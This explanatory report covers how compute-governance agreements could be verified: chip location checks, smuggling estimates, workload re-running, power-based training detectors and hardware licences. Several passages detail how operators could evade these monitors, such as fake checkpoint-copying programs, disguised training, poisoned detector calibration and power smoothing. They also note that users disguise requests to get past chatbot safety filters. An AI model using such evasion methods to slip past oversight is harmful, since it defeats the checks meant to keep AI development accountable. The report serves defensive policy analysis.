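A slow answer proves much less, because cable detours, network congestion and the time the chip needs to compute its signature can all add delay. If the answer had taken 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away by fibre, within a circle that includes both Johor and Guangzhou. The registry therefore needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be. With several servers, it can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

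An owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one in Johor unless somebody steals its key. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem, because a computer in Johor could then answer for the chip in Shenzhen. They think today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Its great advantage is that no foreign inspector has to enter the building, and the owner may have to reveal only a rough location.

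A chip may fail to respond because it is broken, switched off or in a cluster that its owner has disconnected from the internet for good security reasons. The registry could send an inspector after a set period without a response. But if thousands of chips stopped responding at once, it might take weeks to learn whether their owner had moved them.

Nvidia has built software for this kind of check. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia would offer it first for its Blackwell generation. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help a company keep track of its own chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

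The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would remove that choice by requiring location verification on export-controlled advanced chips, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would also have to report chips they learned had been diverted. On 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

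### Smuggling as a test of tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its experience is the best available evidence of how many chips end up in places a government has tried to keep them out of.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled. First, it added up the chips that had left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it estimated how many smuggled chips Chinese dealers had sold, based on the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

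There are two other main public estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

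| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement offers limited reassurance because Epoch AI modelled its dealer-based estimate on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result. The biggest uncertainty in Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

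Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Misclassified goods could explain some of the gap, but it is what one would expect if exporters had hidden the destination from Malaysian customs while importers declared the goods openly in China, where selling the chips is legal.

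Prosecutors have brought several cases. In the largest, the US Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, although $510 million is the only amount the indictment explicitly says reached China. CNAS reports that authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. A plea deal in the much smaller Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s. Most of the other allegations have not been proved in court.

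The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together account for about nine-tenths of the known diverted capacity. Both allegedly involved companies that openly bought very large quantities of chips, and transfer reports and repeated counts could expose that kind of trade. The rest of the market is more scattered. In 2024 reporters found 70 to 100 Chinese dealers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others filling orders for hundreds. Even with a registry, one missing rack might go unnoticed until the next inspection, and by then the chips could have changed hands several times.

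The median estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to China by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A reportedly assumes would escape. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, since American officials had neither compulsory location checks nor China's help. But a government hiding chips would have resources that no smuggler has, and could keep its own inspectors away from the chips.

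### Chips that never cross the border

A Chinese company can use AI chips without smuggling them by renting chips in Malaysia or elsewhere over the internet. The rented chips stay at their registered address, so they pass every location test even while training a Chinese model. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals, which US rules still generally permitted in April 2026.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a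 year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

That is a forecast, made within weeks of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot may keep some access. If the forecast is roughly right, Moonshot was doing a large part of its work on chips that never entered China, and a registry of only owners and addresses would not have shown this. The registry would also need to identify the cloud company's customer and, if that customer was a shell company, who was behind it.

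### What a registry could not recover

China's existing chips would be the hardest to account for. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, including domestic chips, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. In a separate estimate based on how much computing China's AI services would need, ChinaTalk arrived at 2.8 million, but acknowledged that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

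Part of this stock is legal. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese buyers purchased chips equivalent to more than 460,000 H100s from foreign suppliers, including about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Because the sales are complete, the US government has no obvious way to make the owners accept location checks. It could offer future chips or software support in return, but a buyer with a secret use for the chips would refuse.

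The H20 also complicates the counting. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, so ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents makes sense for a limit on training but badly understates how many users they could serve. The choice of measure also affects estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips. 蕃新聞 (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported an Epoch AI study, based mainly on customs records, that put this share at about 18 per cent by number but only about 10 per cent by computing capacity. A registry should therefore record the model of every chip and leave conversion to H100-equivalents until later.

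Older chips are a smaller but longer-lasting problem. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most other designers, and chips sold before then may have passed through several owners without leaving a usable record. Few have a key reliable enough for a registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second, secure processor to existing chips, but this requires finding the chips first.

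Huawei's chips are outside the system for a different reason. Their production does not pass through TSMC, so Western records cannot provide a starting total. Only inspectors in Chinese factories could establish one, and they would have to trust China's figures for everything made before inspections began. China would be equally suspicious of the United States, and its inspectors would want an account of chips in American military and intelligence facilities.

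### What 1.5 per cent could train

The figure of 98.5 per cent comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives an 80 per cent confidence interval instead. It estimates that, if the United States carried out the plan competently, a Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 per cent implied by the first figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

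Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At about that rate, the stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1.5 per cent of that is 750,000.

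If somebody gathered those chips in one place and ran them for 30 days, at the 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the sum would be:

750,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The largest training run in the public record is close to this. Our World in Data, a statistics website, reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The hidden chips could do that much computation in 36 days. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about nine hours, and the 10^24 FLOP level at which MIRI proposes a ban in less than one hour.

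The result could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice the speed assumed here. A developer training in that format would therefore get about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A more generous conversion, which Epoch AI used to estimate the size of a possible national AI project, would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The stock at the end of 2025 alone would give a hidden share of 300,000 chips and a total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

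Gathering the chips in one place would be the hard part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, 750,000 H100-equivalents would need about 0.8 gigawatts, enough to power some 650,000 American homes, and no government could easily hide a site that large from satellites. A cheat would have to split the chips among dozens of sites, then either accept slower training or use them for research and inference, which need less communication between sites.

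Alexander expects a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace. That may be right if the project has to make its own discoveries, but a single large training run is much easier, particularly if the project can steal the algorithms.

He also concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection. This does not follow if the missing 1.5 per cent is a share of the world's stock, as it is in the plan's supplement. China has received about 10 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If all the missing chips were in China, they would make up about 15 per cent of its capacity, leaving only about 85 per cent under inspection.

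## Checking what AI chips are used for

Even a perfect registry of chips would not show how their owners use them. Inspectors at a declared facility therefore have to find out what the chips are computing, which researchers call workload verification. A declared facility is a data centre that its owner has reported to a monitoring body and opened to checks.

Inspectors could find out what AI chips are used for by reading everything on the machines, but no company or government would let them, because a rival would want to steal the model weights, training data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published by the American research organisation RAND, proposes instead that the operator of a data centre declare which models, data and code it ran. The inspector would then have to check that the declared work happened as described,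 that it broke no rule, and that the chips did nothing else.

Checks would take place in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers guarded by both the inspector and the operator. The inspector provides and secures the machines. The operator controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device. The cluster can take in an entire model but releases very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

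### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle reveal a violation on its own. They designed the layers to detect activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and most of the layers would miss much smaller violations.

The most direct evidence would come from security features inside the chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model, and count the certificates so that the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed. The certificates would reveal both false declarations and undeclared jobs. But the operator owns the chips and can attack them in private for years. A graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security chip, in 2020, and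 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that record the data passing between servers or chips. If the traffic does not match the declared job, the inspector knows that something is wrong. Both sides can examine the taps' design, and the makers can put security ahead of speed. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only samples. Taps between servers miss whatever happens inside a server, and taps between chips would require changes to Nvidia's proprietary connections. Encryption makes the traffic unreadable unless the operator shares the keys. Even with readable traffic, nobody had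 worked out by 2025 how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the narrower task of fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster, and proposes a way to do this as raw evidence for later checks.

Analogue sensors measure chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They could show that a declared job took suspiciously long, used more electricity than it needed, or drew power in the wrong pattern. Inspectors could fit them to existing chips, but the measurements are imprecise, so a small hidden job could go undetected. An operator could also hide other work by declaring pointless calculations that it never ran, to account for the chip time it used.

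The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. They need little new technology and can expose any kind of violation, but a state might evade them by using a small, loyal team.

The layers are most useful in combination. A power meter can't confirm that declared work took place, and re-running some of that work can't reveal an undeclared job, but together they could do both. A hidden flaw in the chips might produce false certificates without affecting an inspector's meter on the power cable, and the engineers who planted the flaw might reveal it. Still, the six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyze their data, and certificates and re-running both need tests for disguised code. If the computers or the tests failed, more than one layer could fail.

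Scher and Thiergart put more weight on restricting what the chips can do. They suggest limiting communication between groups of chips, so that a group could serve users but not efficiently join a large training run. They also favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which Baker and colleagues treat as a kind of network tap. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

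### Re-running a sample of the work

To verify a training run, an inspector does not have to repeat all of it. The check has four steps.

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals. These copies are called checkpoints. It also saves the code, data and random settings that led from each checkpoint to the next, and sends the inspector a hash of every file. A hash is a short string calculated from the contents. It does not reveal them, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.
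2. The inspector picks segments between neighbouring checkpoints at random. The operator must not know the choice in advance, or it could behave honestly only in those segments.
3. The operator loads the chosen files into the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The cluster compares the resulting weights with the operator's next checkpoint and reports whether they match.

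For inference, the inspector re-runs a random selection of prompts.

If the operator has falsified a share f of the segments, one randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent samples are all genuine is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share falsified | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
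| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one misreported segment, the inspector needs to check about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of segments misreported, however long the run was. If f is 1 per cent, that is 300 samples. The computing needed to check them depends on how many segments the operator divides the run into. With 10,000 segments, 300 samples are 3 per cent of the training, so checking a run on 100,000 chips would take 3,000 chips in the trusted cluster as long as the original run took. With a million segments, 30 chips would be enough, but the operator would have to store a million checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, those would take up 2 million terabytes.

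The formula covers only recorded work. If an operator trains a second model and leaves it out of the record, f is zero and every sample passes. The inspector has to find that model by accounting for all the time on the chips.

Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a few well-placed falsehoods. An operator could splice two training runs together so that only the segment joining them is false. Checking 300 of 10,000 segments at random would find that segment 3 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the weights jump abruptly.

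A harder trick to counter is a fake training program that copies the next checkpoint from a file disguised as training data. When the inspector re-runs the program, it produces exactly the same checkpoint. The inspector can make this trick harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, neither chosen by the operator. The inspector can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as a model in real training does. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, so an operator with a state's resources might well find a way past them.

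### When honest results differ

Step four is simple only if the same calculation always gives the same answer. On AI chips it often doesn't, because computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1.

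A chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many users' requests it is handling together. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) explains that these small differences can accumulate during training until the final weights differ. In inference, a small difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then be different.

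The inspector could accept results that are merely close, but then the operator can cheat within the tolerance, for instance by running a model that needs slightly less compute than the one it declared. If the comparison catches only half of the false segments that the inspector samples, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − f/2)^n, and the inspector needs about twice as many samples to make up for it. The verifiable inference system described in *EigenAI* (2026) requires results that match to the last bit, so that two parties can settle a dispute by checking whether their answers are equal.

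For inference, exact repetition now looks practical. Baker and colleagues had identified six causes of variation and proposed a remedy for each, including recording random settings, replaying whole batches of requests and switching to whole-number arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that Nvidia chips can reproduce outputs exactly without slowing down. The software must avoid one class of operations whose order is unpredictable. The operator must also record the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests it handled together. The inspector can then use the pattern of rounding errors to identify the hardware and software that produced them. An operator that misreported some of its inference could no longer blame the discrepancy on chance.

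Training is harder to repeat exactly, but it can be done. Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own chips. On graphics processors like Nvidia's, however, operations that run in an unpredictable order have tended to be faster.

### Telling training from inference

Some rules would need a less detailed check. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so an inspector might only need to tell training from inference. In a training step, the model processes some data, then the software calculates how each weight should change and updates the weights. Inference involves only processing the data. The difference shows in network traffic, memory and power use.

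#### Network traffic

Chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights, while chips serving users mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. If these chips run a model with a trillion weights and generate 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, they need to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. To take part in a larger training run, they would have to exchange about 2 terabytes of corrections at every step, which would take more than two days over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second.

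An inspector could enforce this limit without reading any code. But newer distributed training methods weaken the limit by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them. The group can also train on its own, and at the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s would pass MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in just over three weeks.

#### Memory

Training changes a model's weights and stores corrections and other intermediate results, while inference leaves the weights unchanged. An inspector could therefore detect training by comparing two snapshots of a chip's memory, if the inspector could trust the snapshots and recognise the weights in them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let the inspecting body limit how fast chips do arithmetic or read from memory. Writing an answer depends mainly on reading weights quickly, whereas training needs far more arithmetic. But processing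 a long prompt also takes a lot of arithmetic, so a strict limit on arithmetic speed would slow honest users too.

#### Power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at irregular times. Updating the weights during training also causes a short dip in a single chip's power use, because the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory.

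#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs all three differences. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference. A grader then scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights. An operator could run the attempts in one data centre and send them, as ordinary text, to another for training. The first site would pass any test for inference, even though it was doing much of the computation needed to improve a model. It would receive new weights from time to time, but so does a data centre that serves a regularly updated model to customers.

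Re-running also becomes less reliable. The model generates its own training data as it learns, so the inspector cannot require the data to follow a random order fixed in advance.

One alternative is to examine what the models are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatic classifiers that would check the prompts, outputs and tool use in all inference for forbidden research. Users could disguise their requests, much as they already do to get past chatbots' safety filters. The classifiers would also have to cover nearly all AI chips, because inference needs so few. This would be far more intrusive than metering power, since software would be reading everyone's conversations.

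### What the prototypes can detect

Most of the measurements published in the second half of 2026 concern power use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 open-weight language models in training and inference, along with 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier on the recordings. Using five seconds of current measurements, the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

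They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them. The fourth trains only a small set of added weights, in brief updates between long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The fourth disguise resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, which also alternates inference with short updates, so reinforcement learning may be hard to detect even when nobody is hiding it.

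The chip's own sensors can do nearly as well when the operator is honest. An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent accuracy with them, but only 43 per cent against the hardest disguise it tested. The operator also controls the software that reports the sensor readings and could replay old ones.

A classifier trained on known ways of disguising a workload may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. On one H200 GPU running a very small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second recordings across five kinds of disguise.

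The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, during most of which the chip was idle. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but inspectors would still have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating anything.

A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the detector relies on. Kimpson added 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every recording of the best-hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. It still detected openly run training, so testing it with that did not reveal the problem either. The inspector would have to supervise the original recordings and test the detector with examples of well-hidden training.

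#### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the building's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. Their software tracks the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

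Of eight ways to hide a training run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. At its strongest, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training a model to the same quality this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute. An operator might accept the extra compute for a secret military project, but would lose much of the advantage of cheating.

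All the power readings in this study came from a simulation. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a cycle similar to training's can also trigger it. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm.

#### How much work power readings can rule out

The same three researchers reached a less encouraging result when they asked how much work a chip had done. Different operations use different amounts of energy, so a total in joules does not give a total in FLOP. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they derived a limit on the hidden work that a power reading could miss:

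hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of its energy cost per operation + range of idle energy) ÷ energy cost per hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly depending on the numbers involved. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51. Suppose the declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The operator can choose numbers that make it cheap and spend the energy it saves on hidden work:

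0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

Uncertainty about idle power adds another 0.26, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed one because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

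Re-running the declared work under known conditions, together with other restrictions, lowered the limit on hidden work about 20-fold, to 0.059. That is still a lot at a large site. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could pass MIRI's general limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Power readings are therefore much better for identifying what kind of work chips are doing than for proving that they did nothing else.

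### How close the methods are to use

Re-running inference exactly is the closest to a working tool, since it works on ordinary Nvidia chips. Companies already sell chips with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But those partners were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect a hostile state could break current versions of Confidential Computing.

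Power probes have worked on single chips in a laboratory, and the data-centre meter has worked only in simulation. When Baker and colleagues surveyed these methods in 2025, three were still designs: the complete system of job certificates, network taps that could verify an entire workload, and trusted clusters that rival states would both accept.

Few researchers have published estimates of when these methods could be ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research, but thought that giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology. Funding has been small for the scale of the work. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on such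 processors, and funding announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally that was expected to total $2 million to $10 million.

Manufacturing the devices would take more time. Baker and colleagues recommend that outside experts try to break each device before anyone mass-produces it. For precise accounting, inspectors might need a sensor or tap on every AI chip, including the millions already in use. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

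## Licences and off-switches built into chips

If inspectors discover a forbidden training run, the owner of the chips may refuse to stop it. Several researchers have therefore designed hardware controls, which are features in or attached to a chip that report on its use, restrict its use or disable the chip. The most direct control would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly obtained permission to use it.

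### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The regulator signs licences with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

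1. The owner sends the regulator the identification numbers of its chips, perhaps with their location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip. The licence gives the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 ticks of the chip's internal clock.
3. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature and the chip number, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before. The owner therefore can't copy a licence to another chip or use it twice.
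4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory, then runs normally while it counts down the allowance.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for a new licence.

An allowance of 10^15 ticks lasts about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion ticks a second. The regulator shuts the chip down by not renewing the licence. A "stop" signal would be unreliable, because the owner could block it by disconnecting the chip. In Petrie's version an unlicensed chip does no computing, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that would keep running at reduced capacity.

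Licences would be a slow off-switch. Petrie guesses that a chip may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. With room for 100 and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days. If the regulator stopped renewals just after issuing new licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could still perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP before they expired, six times the EU's threshold. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Shorter licences would let the regulator stop chips sooner, but a broken connection to the regulator could then soon stop honest users' chips too.

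### Splitting the power to sign

If a single regulator holds the private key, anyone who steals it can license any number of chips. The remedy is to require several signatures. Suppose five governments each hold a key and the chip accepts a licence only with three valid signatures. Any three governments can then keep the chips running or stop them by refusing to sign, because the other two can't renew a licence.

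The governments could also split one key into five shares. In a toy example, the key is 7 and is hidden in the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². The five shares are the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. With the first three shares, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key. They can also produce a signature without assembling the key in one place.

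Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider several rules in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, including one where any single government's signature is enough and one where every government must sign, which lets any one of them stop the chips. The table assumes that each government has a 1 per cent chance of losing its key and a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

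| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance that lost keys stop the chips | Chance that thieves can forge licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |

Backups would lower the risk of losing keys. But if all five governments used the same software to store their keys, one flaw could expose all the keys, and the real risks would be much higher than these.

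Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can sign new firmware that skips the licence check. Requiring three of five governments to approve licences therefore achieves little if one company, or a government that can give that company orders, can change the firmware alone. Firmware updates need to require the same three-of-five approval.

### Limits on links, and guarantees for each model

A simple licence determines whether a chip may run, but not what it may compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, which is to limit communication between groups of chips. A data centre could do this with slow cables, or a manufacturer could build the limit into the chips. Once in place, the limit doesn't need to be renewed and can't be used to shut an owner down.

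Its weakness is that training now needs fewer fast connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a slow connection, a hundredfold saving would cut each exchange of corrections from more than two days to about half an hour.

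The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and others described in three reports in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all the AI chip's data would have to pass through this second chip. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes versions built into new chips, fitted to existing ones or added through firmware.

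The guarantee processor could limit the total computation used to train a model, rather than the computation done on each chip. It would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and one cluster has already used 6 × 10^23 on a model. If it sends the weights to a second cluster, the receipt goes with them, and the second cluster can add only 4 × 10^23 before its processors block further training. A limit that counted each chip's work separately would not account for training split between clusters in this way.

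The participating governments could require several signatures for any change to the rules, so that even a powerful state couldn't relax them alone. Such a state could still leave gradually by making chips without enclosures. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest either configuring the hardware so that it can verify claims but not stop anything, or giving every chip a permanent minimum of permitted uses. They compare this minimum to a bill of rights, and it would let small clusters and approved models keep running without a licence. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it, and a model that regulators had permanently approved might turn out to be dangerous.

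Even a perfect guarantee processor can't detect how people use a chip's output. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### The Compute Pause Button

In June 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues, a group that included a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI, combined many of these ideas in a proposal for a global "Compute Pause Button". It has three layers:

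- **Hardware** would cap computation, require licences, limit links between chips and encrypt finished models until an oversight body released them.
- **Tracking** would cover chipmaking equipment, finished chips and the customers of cloud companies.
- **Law** would control exports and set production quotas for chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs.

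The trigger would be a compute threshold. The proposal mentions thresholds that regulators have used or discussed, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster (about 100,000 H100s at full speed). Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. They would instead use such tests to adjust the threshold, lowering it when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This requires accurate figures for the compute used for each new model.

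Their own ratings show how far the hardware is from supporting a pause.

| Control | What it limits | Research needed | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in firmware | Whether a chip runs | Up to a year | Low |
| Limits on links | Size of a cluster | Less than a year | Medium |
| FlexHEG | Compute per model, among other things | Several years | High |

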